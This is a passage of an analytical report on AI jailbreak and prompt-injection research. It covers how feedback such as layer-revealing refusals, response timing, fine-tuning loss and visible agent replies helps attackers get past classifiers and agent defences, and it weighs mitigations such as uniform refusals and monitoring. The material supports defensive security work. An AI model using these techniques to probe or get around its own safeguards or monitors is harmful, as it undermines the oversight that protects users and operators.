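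UK AISI notes that Constitutional Classifiers are designed to resist less skilled attackers, who may have smaller query budgets and less time. Sharma and colleagues also had non-experts in mind. For attackers like these, the contests are more relevant evidence than the automated attack, because even experienced participants rarely succeeded in the time they had.

But a universal jailbreak can be reused by people who did not find it. A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks scores discoverability and ease of use separately. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, while one that is already public gets full marks. The ease-of-use score assumes that the attacker already has the technique. A finished attack like UK AISI's would become far more dangerous if someone leaked it, even if the classifiers stayed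 the same. UK AISI has withheld its attack texts and some details of the method for this reason.

The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve the problem, because it sees the attack as a general method of searching for weaknesses, not a single flaw that a company can patch. It recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests, as some of the detectors for repeated queries do. A search that takes hundreds of thousands of queries and triggers many flags produces plenty of evidence for this kind of monitoring to detect.

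Monitoring is less useful once an attacker has found a working jailbreak, because using it may take only a few queries, and someone else can send them from a new account. The monitor therefore has to catch the attacker while they are still developing it. Neither the contests nor the institute's study tested whether a monitor would.

### Changes and re-tests in 2026

UK AISI told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both reproduced it and developed measures against it. Anthropic's early findings, which Davies and colleagues include in an appendix, suggest that classifiers that read a model's internal activity may be harder to attack in this way than those that read only text. Training on successful attacks may also help catch new ones.

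A third option is to choose at random between two similar classifiers for each request. This may improve robustness even if the attack works on each classifier separately, because the attacker can't be sure whether a different reply came from a change to the request or a change of classifier. The institute did not study highly random classifiers. Attackers got around randomness in image classifiers by averaging over repeated trials, so random selection may only increase the number of queries needed.

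*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic system that does read the model's internal activity. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. The earlier output classifier saw only the answer, so attackers could get Claude to write in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the request. In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation required. The trial began on December 1, 2025, a few days after the institute's attack, which was therefore probably on an earlier version.

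Human testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the new system. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the eight target questions. In an earlier test of the previous generation, testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities, including four universal jailbreaks, in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably more robust, but this is weak evidence.

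Participants in a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist. In the programme for an intermediate version of the classifiers, they found none in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of misuse, which is closer to the monitoring that UK AISI recommends. At the end of June, the company knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Attackers can still get one bit of feedback from each request, because Fable 5 tells users when it has blocked one.

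In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of several companies' models. It assembled 1,500 attacks from known jailbreak techniques, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but 63 of the random attacks were universal against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak this way would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

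These attacks were static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that learn from the target's replies, including the institute's, because running them across the whole test would have cost too much. The $14,000 is therefore the estimated minimum cost of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit, and a feedback-guided search could cost less. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5 were feedback-guided, although that study did not look for universal jailbreaks.

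Tests of OpenAI's models show a similar gap. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found one that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. Finding it took about six hours, according to DigitalToday, a South Korean news site. OpenAI then patched the system, but a configuration problem prevented a final check of the fix. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that UK AISI also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, and that OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about.

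The institute's experts may have had access that outsiders lack. During tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI let UK AISI read its safety monitors' reasoning and turned off some enforcement. If the experts had similar access in 2026, an outsider would need longer than six hours. Neither company appears to have published a re-test using the institute's one-bit attack, so it is unclear how well their current safeguards would resist it.

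## Layered safeguards that reveal which layer refused

UK AISI's one-bit attack depended on knowing whether a classifier had blocked a request. On many AI services, a refusal can come from an input classifier, the model itself or an output classifier. A harmful answer gets through only if all three layers fail. If a refusal shows which layer produced it, the attacker also learns how far the request got.

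### Three hundred attempts or a million

Suppose an attacker has 100 candidate tricks for each layer, and exactly one works on each. If every refusal identifies its layer, the attacker can vary the first trick until the refusals start coming from the next layer, keep the one that worked, and repeat. This takes at most

$$100+100+100=300$$

attempts. If all refusals look the same, the attacker learns almost nothing until all three tricks are right at once, and may have to try

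$$100\times100\times100=1{,}000{,}000$$

combinations. The page fault in TENEX gave password guessers the same advantage by confirming one character at a time.

The gap is smaller when more of the tricks work. With 10 working tricks out of 100 for each layer, the attacker would need about 28 attempts on average if refusals identify the layer and about 1,000 if they don't. The gap shrinks further if one trick gets past several layers, or if some layers block very little.

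*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an old open model. The main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests when the model had no safeguards. A guard classifier alone lowered this to 3%, and a method that compares the model's answers across slightly altered copies of a request lowered it to 65%. None of the other five made a measurable difference on its own. A seven-layer system may therefore have only one or two layers that hinder an attacker. The guard classifier also did worse against a different attack, letting through 19% of requests even though that attack had a thirtieth of the search budget.

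Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried to predict the whole system's performance from tests of its separate layers. Their predictions underestimated the attacker's success wherever the data allowed a clear comparison. A tester therefore has to attack the assembled system, and the result will depend partly on what that system reveals.

### Three attacks on one layered system

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a layered system they had built from open models. Qwen3-14B answered the requests, and Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model prompted with a few examples, classified both the inputs and the outputs. This was the strongest combination they tried.

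The requests came from ClearHarm, a set of questions about causing harm with weapons. The set excludes questions with legitimate uses. An attack counted as successful only if a judging model gave the answer the highest scores for being specific and convincing.

| Attack | What guided it | Success rate | Computing used to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewriting | Nothing; 40 independent rewrites of each request | 0% | – |
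| Staged attack | Which layer refused | 71% | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
| Transfer attack | Scores from a surrogate, then checks on the target's separate classifiers | 33% | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

The team tried three existing attacks that don't adapt to their target, and persuasive rewriting worked best. The staged attack dealt with the layers one at a time. The team developed the transfer attack on a surrogate that used a different model, Qwen3, with a simpler prompt for its classifiers. The costs exclude the team's earlier trials of different settings.

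The rise from 0% to 71% reflects several differences between the two attacks. The persuasive rewrites target only the model's own refusals, whereas the staged attack was designed to defeat all three layers. The staged attack also had far more attempts. Its published settings imply about 5 million queries to the input classifier alone, compared with 40 per request for the rewrites. The 71% figure also comes from the best of four versions of the staged attack.

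McKenzie and colleagues describe the transfer result as initial evidence that an attack is feasible without access to the target. But to save time, they chose among the candidate attacks by testing them on the target's classifiers separately, which required more access than the staged attacker had. They say an attacker could instead test pairs of candidates on the whole system and treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem. This would take more queries, and they did not measure how well it would work.

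The two attacks also used different training examples, search lengths and limits on the length of the added text, so the 38-point gap between them doesn't measure how much an attacker loses when a service hides which layer refused. To measure that, a tester would run the staged attack twice with the same number of queries, once with refusals that identify the layer and once with refusals that all look the same. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), a summary of the study, calls knowledge of the layer critical to the staged attack. The counting argument makes this plausible, but the published results don't include that comparison.

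Some conditions favoured the defender. The team set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, a rate it considers impractically high for most uses. Classifiers that refused fewer would probably also have let more attacks through. The harmless requests came from ordinary conversations and from a collection of questions that models often refuse by mistake.

The attacker also benefited because the classifiers had no special training for the task and the output classifier checked the answer only once it was complete. McKenzie and colleagues say their transfer attack would not work against an output classifier that checks the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does. But they found weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking individual layers, so the general approach is not limited to their own test system.

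### Notices, wording and response times

The simplest leak is a notice that a classifier blocked the request. In 2025, Claude Opus 4's API gave such a notice. GPT-5 did not, but McKenzie and colleagues report that an attacker could work out which layer had refused from side channels over successive queries.

The wording of a refusal can be one such side channel. A classifier often triggers the same sentence every time, while the model's own refusals tend to vary. Response time is another, because a system that stops at the input classifier can reply before the model has written anything.

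*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) measured how reliably an outsider can read these signals. The researchers built 162 test systems by combining nine safeguard products, six ways of reporting a block and three models. Using 40 prompts per system and no prior knowledge of it, their method detected the safeguard every time. It also distinguished safeguard blocks from model refusals on new prompts, with an average F1 score of 98%. The F1 score penalises both missed blocks and false identifications.

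Hiding one signal would not have been enough to conceal the safeguards. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary by Mindgard, a security company involved in the research, reports that a method using only the reply's technical format, such as its status code, still detected 67% of them. A language model that read only the text detected 86%, but it also falsely detected a safeguard in a third of the control tests that had none. Timing was less reliable than format or wording, because an unprotected model sometimes gives a short, quick answer to a malicious prompt.

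These were test systems, but Anthropic's documentation shows that, as of late 2026, its live service still reveals which layer refused. *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal: a classifier block, which carries a special marker; a failed input check, which returns an error code; and a refusal by the model, which arrives as ordinary text. *Refusals and fallback* adds that the marker usually comes with the policy area that triggered the block, such as cybersecurity or biology. A block can also arrive partway through an answer, so the attacker knows that the request passed any check that runs before the model starts writing.

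Anthropic charges for some of this feedback. It bills users for blocked requests in biology and two other areas, even if they receive no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Blocked cybersecurity requests are free unless the answer has already started. The company charges only in areas where it has measured few false alarms. In the cost formula from Debenedetti and colleagues, the charge raises the price of a flagged query from nothing to about that of any other query, far below the penalty of an account ban.

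### What it costs to hide the layer

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the service could have the model write the refusal, so that it varies in the same way as the model's own refusals.

Uniform refusals might also have hampered UK AISI's attack on Constitutional Classifiers, because the attack's one bit of feedback becomes less reliable if the attacker can't tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Neither study tested this.

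Hiding which layer refused would deprive honest users of useful information. Anthropic warns that legitimate work in cybersecurity, biology and machine learning can trigger its classifiers, and says that users can usually get an answer by sending the blocked request to another Claude model. Software can make this switch automatically because the block has a marker. In the consumer app, users can edit a blocked message and retry, and people who do defensive security work can apply for verified access. A researcher who received only a generic refusal would not know which of these to try. A service also can't openly offer an automatic switch and hide the layer, because the switch would reveal that a classifier had intervened.

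The operator still needs an internal record of which layer refused. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests, each as a picture of text, to the same open model behind two different classifiers. The system refused all 100 with the first classifier and 91 with the second, so the two looked similarly safe. But the first classifier had produced 99 of the refusals in its run. The second had produced none, because it could process only text, so all 91 refusals in its run had come from the model. If an attacker found a way past the model's own refusals, the second classifier would offer no protection against requests sent as pictures.

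To prevent timing leaks, McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every layer even after an earlier one has flagged the request. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) explains that the delays from the input classifier, the model and the output classifier add up, and cites delays of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different safeguard models. Allowed requests already go through every layer, so only refused ones would take longer. The operator would also pay for the model to write answers that nobody will see.

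Hiding a block that occurs partway through an answer would be harder, because the service would have to withhold the whole answer until the output classifier had finished, and users could no longer read along as the model writes. Response times may still differ even if the service runs every layer, since a short refusal takes less time to write than a long answer.

The team's third recommendation is that companies not release their classifiers, or closely related models, as downloads or separate services, because attackers could use them as surrogates. Withholding them would deprive smaller developers of tools for protecting their own products, and outside researchers of systems to test. The restriction might not have stopped the team's own transfer attack, whose surrogate and target used models from different companies. The team also suggests training the classifiers on private data so that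 they resemble public models less.

Keeping a classifier private doesn't stop an attacker from imitating it. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated method that sends requests to a hidden safeguard and trains a surrogate on its decisions. The method concentrates on cases where the surrogate and the safeguard disagree, so it gets more information from each reply as the surrogate improves. A private classifier therefore still needs query limits and monitoring for this kind of systematic probing.

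### Training loss from a fine-tuning service

A company can also leak information about a model through a different product. Several AI companies sell fine-tuning, which lets customers further train a version of a model on their own examples. The service reports the training loss, which measures how far the model's output is from what the customer wants. Customers use this number to check whether the training is working.

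*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used this loss as score feedback for prompt injections against Google's Gemini models. The loss was a noisy measure of whether a change to an injection had made the attacker's chosen output more likely, so an attacker could get a graded signal even if the chat interface returned only text.

The team tested 40 prompt injections from a public benchmark. In a control run, they gave the search random numbers instead of the loss and changed nothing else.

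| Model | Unmodified injection | Search with random numbers | Search with the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

This control separates feedback from extra attempts more cleanly than the layered-safeguard study does. The search that used the training loss added 20.7 percentage points on one model and 21.5 on the other, while the search that changed the injections at random added 18.8 and 16.3. Both searches tested every version of each injection on the target and counted the best one, so even the control had some help from the target's replies. With only 40 injections, the 20.7-point gain amounts to about eight more successes.

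The benefit of the loss largely disappeared on a newer model. Of the attacks developed on Gemini 1.0 Pro, 86.5% succeeded against Gemini 2.0 Flash if the search had used the loss, and 82.5% if it had used random numbers. This difference is within the variation between repeated tests.

The attack needed 90 fine-tuning requests per injection, which took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Fine-tuning was free at the time, and other charges for all the team's attacks totaled less than $10.

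Labunets and colleagues told Google about the leak in November 2024. In April 2025, Google restricted the training settings so that customers could no longer connect a reported loss to a single input. The service still reports a loss, but the restrictions also give honest developers less control over training.

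## Prompt injection tests that vary what the attacker learns

The fine-tuning attack on Gemini used a number that Google returned directly to the attacker. Attackers who plant instructions on a web page usually get much less feedback. Someone else's agent reads the page and responds to its own user, so the attacker may never learn whether any agent followed the instructions.

An attacker's feedback depends on where the injected text is and what it instructs the agent to do. An attacker who plants a review instructing shopping agents to recommend a product sees at most a change in sales. If the instruction is to email the attacker a file, the attacker learns only whether the file arrives. A missing file may mean that the agent ignored the instruction or that no agent read the page. An attacker who owns the website learns more, because the server's logs show which pages an agent requests next.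 An attacker who writes to an email assistant that answers automatically can read its replies.

Most tests show the attacker more than someone who plants a web page would see, often including everything the agent wrote and did. To apply the results to a planted page, we need to know how much of the attacker's success came from the extra information and how much from extra attempts.

### Repeating an attack without learning from it

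An attacker who gets no feedback can still plant the same text many times. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured the effect of this repetition in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times.

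The agent resisted all 25 tries in about a fifth of cases. If every try had the same 57% chance of success, nearly every attack would have succeeded at least once. Repetition therefore helped only where the agent's response varied between tries.

CAISI also worked with testers from UK AISI to develop new attacks for the same model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace and tested them on others. On the test tasks, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings (travel, banking and workplace chat). The 70-point rise reflects both practice against the model and the attack writers' skill, so it doesn't measure the effect of feedback alone. But it shows that attackers who have practised on a model can succeed against it on tasks they have never tried.

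### Fifteen rounds with the replies visible

Jain and colleagues built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model controls one piece of text that a defending model reads. In one, the defender decides whether to accept a conference paper and the attacker writes the authors' response to the reviews. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's replies and the scoring program's feedback. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

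Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 battles. The table gives the share of battles the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
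| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues published on the conference's website gives a slightly higher range after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

A test that stopped after one round would have made all three models look almost invulnerable. But by round 15 the attacker has had more attempts as well as more information. Fifteen independent blind attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed

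$$1-0.99^{15} \approx 14\%$$

of the time, which is not far below the result for Gemini. The zeros for the other two models don't rule out this explanation. Each comes from 315 battles, and a true first-round rate of up to about 0.95% could easily produce no successes in 315 tries. Over 15 rounds, that rate would give 13%, more than either model's actual figure.

However, the attempts may not be independent. Four of the 21 scenarios produced 70 of the 108 successes, and six produced none, so repetition may have added less than the formula implies. A model that writes 15 attacks without seeing its earlier drafts may also produce nearly the same text each time.

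The attackers won 3 battles in the first round and 32 in the next two, which suggests that repetition alone does not explain their success. If all the attempts had been equally good, wins per round would have stayed level or fallen, because the easiest battles end first. The second and third attempts must therefore have been better than the first. The attackers may have learned from the first reply, or they may have started with a cautious probe because they had rounds to spare.

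Jain and colleagues tested whether seeing feedback helps attackers more than repeated attempts alone. They used three scenarios, two attacking models and two defenders, and allowed 15 attempts per battle. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that could see neither won none of 36. The blind attackers had up to 540 attempts in total. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that all 540 would fail was about 0.4%. Blind repetition therefore can't explain the attackers' success on these scenarios.

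The result still doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the blind attackers lost the record of their own attempts as well as the defender's replies, so they couldn't avoid repeating themselves. A third group that saw its own attempts but no replies would separate the two effects. The history also helped one attacking model much more than the other. With it visible, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

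In another experiment, Jain and colleagues gave the defender memory of earlier rounds. Opus attacked three models on three scenarios and won 31 of 54 battles when the defender started afresh each round, but only 17 when the defender could see the earlier rounds. The argument that extra information cannot hurt the best attacker assumes a fixed defender, and here the defender also learned from earlier rounds. Agents that read a planted web page usually lack this advantage, because each one works for a new user and has no record of earlier attempts.

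The team also saved the text from 62 winning battles and replayed it, attempt by attempt, in fresh sessions. The replay succeeded 67% of the time against the original defender and 12% of the time against the other two. Transfer between models varied greatly with direction. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker who has practiced on the target model can therefore keep much of the benefit of feedback after the feedback stops, but usually loses most of it after practicing on a different model.

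### Three injections with the feedback removed in parts

The *CoER* experiment by Zhang and colleagues fixed the number of attempts at three and separately withheld several kinds of information from the attacker. The attacker inserts text into an agent's tool results, such as a search page or an inbox. All three injections can occur in one task, so the attacker can see how the agent responds to the first before writing the second. It sees the agent's visible messages and actions but not its private reasoning, and it is told only that the attack hasn't worked yet.

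The target was an undefended Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,187 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| What the attacker received | Successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 460 | 38.8% |
| Everything except how the agent behaved after an injection | 437 | 36.8% |
| Feedback history taken from other tasks | 427 | 36.0% |
| Everything except its own earlier attempts | 425 | 35.8% |
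| No record of the agent's actions and no history | 351 | 29.6% |

The first and last rows differ by 109 attacks, or 9.2 percentage points. Extra attempts can't explain the difference, since both attackers had at most three injections. But the attacker in the last row lost the record of the agent's actions, which provides more than feedback. It also shows what the agent was doing before the first injection, which helps an attacker write text that fits the task.

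In a separate run, an attacker with the full record but only one injection succeeded 28.6% of the time, nearly as often as the attacker with three injections and no record. With the record, a second injection raised the rate to 37.2% and a third to 39.3%.

The attacker given histories from other tasks is the kind of control that the re-test of twelve defences lacked. It recovered 76 of the 109 lost successes. It apparently still had the current record of the agent's actions, which probably accounts for much of the recovery. Only the remaining 33 successes, or 2.8 points, depended on having the right history, and a gap of that size could be chance. The margin of error on a difference between two runs of 1,187 cases each is about 4 points, although using the same cases in both should make the comparison somewhat more precise.

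Zhang and colleagues had also trained their attacker with feedback, rewarding it for successful attacks in tasks where it could see the record. It may do badly without the record because the situation is unfamiliar. An attacker trained without the record might have exceeded 29.6%, in which case the 9.2 points overstate what feedback adds.

This attacker also needs an unusual amount of access. The owner of an online shop could plant text on several pages and watch an agent move between them, but someone who leaves one comment on another person's site could not do either.

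The research mainly aimed to train a more robust agent, but tests of that agent also show how much repetition can matter when a single attack almost always fails. One attempt by a saved version of the attacker succeeded on 3 of the 1,187 cases, or 0.25%. The team then used four versions of the attacker and made two attempts with each. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 59 cases, or 5.0%, though no attempt used anything learned from the others. Eight independent attempts at 0.25% would have reached only 2.0%, but different versions of the attacker can find different weaknesses. The formula for repeated attempts therefore underestimated the success rate against this agent, whereas it overestimated the rate in the CAISI test.

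### A swarm of attacking agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker built at Google DeepMind that gets many more attempts. It consists of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can try up to 20 injections on the target, for a total of up to 320, and receives a score and a record of the target's response after each one. The agents post notes on a shared board and can look up the best injections found so far, so each can build on what the others learn.

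The team wrote 100 scenarios in which the attacker tries to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. For example, a user asks for help booking a tutoring session, and the injected instruction is to record a blood-pressure reading. Because the action is harmless, the model has to detect that the instruction didn't come from the user and can't rely on the action looking dangerous.

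The attacker learns far more from the score than whether the attack succeeded. The model earns 0.4 for calling the right tool and up to 0.6 more for filling in the details correctly, and only a nearly perfect score counts as a success. Someone who plants text on a web page would rarely see a half-completed action in a stranger's account.

With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm failed in these shares of the scenarios:

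| Target | After 150 queries | After 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |

Three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, resisted prompt injection in 1% to 5% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 1% after 320.

The fall from 87% to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon came with both more attempts and more feedback, and the team didn't run a blind swarm for comparison. The pace of the successes is weak evidence that learning mattered. The first 150 queries broke 13 scenarios. The next 170 broke 21 of the remaining 87, when the same pace would have broken about 13, or fewer if the easy scenarios had gone first. The later injections were probably better than the earlier ones, but with so few successes the difference could also be luck.

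The attacker's skill made a large difference even when the feedback and the number of queries stayed the same. After 150 queries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73% of the time against a swarm running on the same model and 34% of the time against a swarm running on Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the stronger model checked the list of best injections more often after trying its prepared ideas, and so converged on promising approaches sooner.

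### Hiding the target's reasoning

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether reading the target's reasoning helps an attacker. They kept the target's reasoning setting the same in both conditions and changed only whether the attacker could read the reasoning, which avoided a weakness of Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment. The attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had 150 queries per scenario.

| Target | Resistance with reasoning hidden | Resistance with reasoning visible | Difference |
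|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 9% | 2 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 61% | 12 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 92% | 8 points |

Each figure comes from 100 scenarios, so the two-point differences are well within sampling error. The 12-point difference could also be chance, because its 95% margin is about 13 points if we treat the two runs as independent samples. The 8-point difference is smaller but less likely to be chance. The attack succeeded on Gemini 4 Argon eight times with the reasoning visible and never with it hidden, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

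Letting the attacker see the target's reasoning lowered resistance by an average of 6 points across the four targets, with a margin of error of about 5 points. This is reasonable evidence that hiding the reasoning helps, but the effect is much smaller than the difference between a weak attacker and a strong one. The effect may also depend on the attacker, and the team reports this comparison only for attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

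### Lessons carried from one scenario to the next

The swarm's largest measured gain came from information that an ordinary query count doesn't measure. Each team starts with a strategy from a shared collection, and each strategy describes an approach and gives examples that have worked. In some runs, whenever the swarm succeeded with an approach that wasn't in the collection, a language model added it as a new strategy for later scenarios.

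The table shows how often Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 queries under three versions of this arrangement.

| Attacker | Empty collection, never updated | Strategies from attacks on an older Gemini, never updated | Empty at first, updated after successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35% | 34% | 5% |

For the stronger attacker, keeping lessons from earlier scenarios cut the target's resistance from 35% to 5%. The target, the scenarios and the limit of 150 queries per scenario were the same, and the 30-point difference is far too large to be sampling error. Resistance may have ended below 5%, because that figure includes the early scenarios, when the swarm had few or no lessons to use.

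Strategies from an older Gemini model made almost no difference to the stronger attacker, which suggests that it needed strategies from the current target. The weaker attacker benefited from both kinds, perhaps because it had more to gain from ideas that the stronger one could think of by itself.

As in the password attacks that learn across accounts, a success against one target helps the attacker with the next. A successful injection is evidence of how the model treats instructions in general. A limit of 150 queries per scenario allows up to 15,000 queries over the whole test, and an attacker who remembers the results can learn from all of them. A company whose model runs in millions of separate conversations can't assume that an attacker starts from nothing in each one.

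For the same reason, the order of the scenarios affects the result when the attacker keeps what it learns from earlier ones. If the first ten happen to be hard, the attacker has little to learn from. Testers could repeat the run with the scenarios in a different order and report the success rate on the last few scenarios as well as the average.

### What a failed attack shows

Static tests can make the same models look much safer. CAISI helped analyse a public contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Contestants used an interactive interface, so they could see how an agent responded and try again.

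Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the contest's attacks succeed when replayed on recent Gemini models and some newer versions of Claude. The swarm's 34% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon is far higher, but feedback doesn't explain the whole gap. The swarm's goals were harmless, so its attacks looked less suspicious, and the team had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. The replayed attacks also came from people working against other models.

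A small comparison on more conventional tasks gave much lower success rates. It used 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the target, GLM-5.3 as the attacker and the outside defences switched on. A version of the swarm succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries, and an existing open-source adaptive attack succeeded in 2. In the main test, Gemini 3.6 Flash had resisted only 1% of the time after 320 queries from a stronger attacker.

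An attack can also fail because it uses its information badly. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr adapted two jailbreak methods to AgentDojo: GCG, which uses the target's gradients, and TAP, a search that needs only the target's replies. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the study showed that gradient-based attacks are less effective on larger and newer models. A tester who relied on such an attack might conclude that the model could withstand an attacker with full access, when a strong language model with much less information could still attack it successfully.

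At the other extreme, some tests give the attacker no feedback. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) specifies an attacker who draws from a fixed set of inputs and never learns how the detector responded. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) also limits its threat model to static attacks. It trains a model to respond to text containing an injection as it would have responded without one. This lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for a small Gemma model, which still completed nearly as many ordinary tasks. The result is good evidence about an attacker who plants a standard text without checking whether it works, but it doesn't show how the model would do against one who practises on it.

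Access to feedback doesn't help an attacker that never receives a useful signal. Zhang and colleagues tested their finished agent by continuing to train the attacker against it, and the attacker's success rate rose from 0.36% to a peak of only 0.59%. At the starting rate, feedback that shows only whether an attack worked provides about 0.03 bits of information per attempt on average, because almost every attempt fails. The low peak may mean that the agent is very robust, or that the attacker had too few successes to learn from.

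Running the same attack on other targets is one way to tell these cases apart. If it fails against all of them, the attack itself may be too weak. With 320 queries, the swarm succeeded in 90% to 99% of scenarios against each of the six other models, so its lower success rate against Gemini 4 Argon is evidence that Argon is harder to attack.

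## How to adjust a test result to what the real attacker can see

The swarm that succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon had up to 320 scored attempts at each scenario. An attacker who plants text on a web page may get no reply, while one who buys the same agent can practise on it for weeks. Operators therefore have to adjust a published success rate for the feedback their own likely attackers can get. Some researchers think testers should have modelled those attackers from the start.

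### The strongest attacker or the likeliest one

Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should give the attacker complete knowledge of the defence. A system that withstands an attacker who sees everything also withstands one who sees less, but the reverse doesn't follow. They call resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner once tested defences against such an attacker to show that some failed even then, and they now discourage others from citing that work to justify weak tests.

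Random testing also misses rare failures. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

The re-tests of image and language-model defences support this view, because weak tests had made most of those defences look robust. Nasr and colleagues think adaptive testing of language-model defences is worse than testing of image classifiers was a decade earlier.

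*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that much of this research protects against attackers who don't exist. A common example was an attacker making tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Anyone with that goal could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

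Either the attacker or the defender may move first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. If the defender builds the model first, attackers can fit their method to it. Most research assumes the model comes first, but a spam filter that its operator updates every day is somewhere in between.

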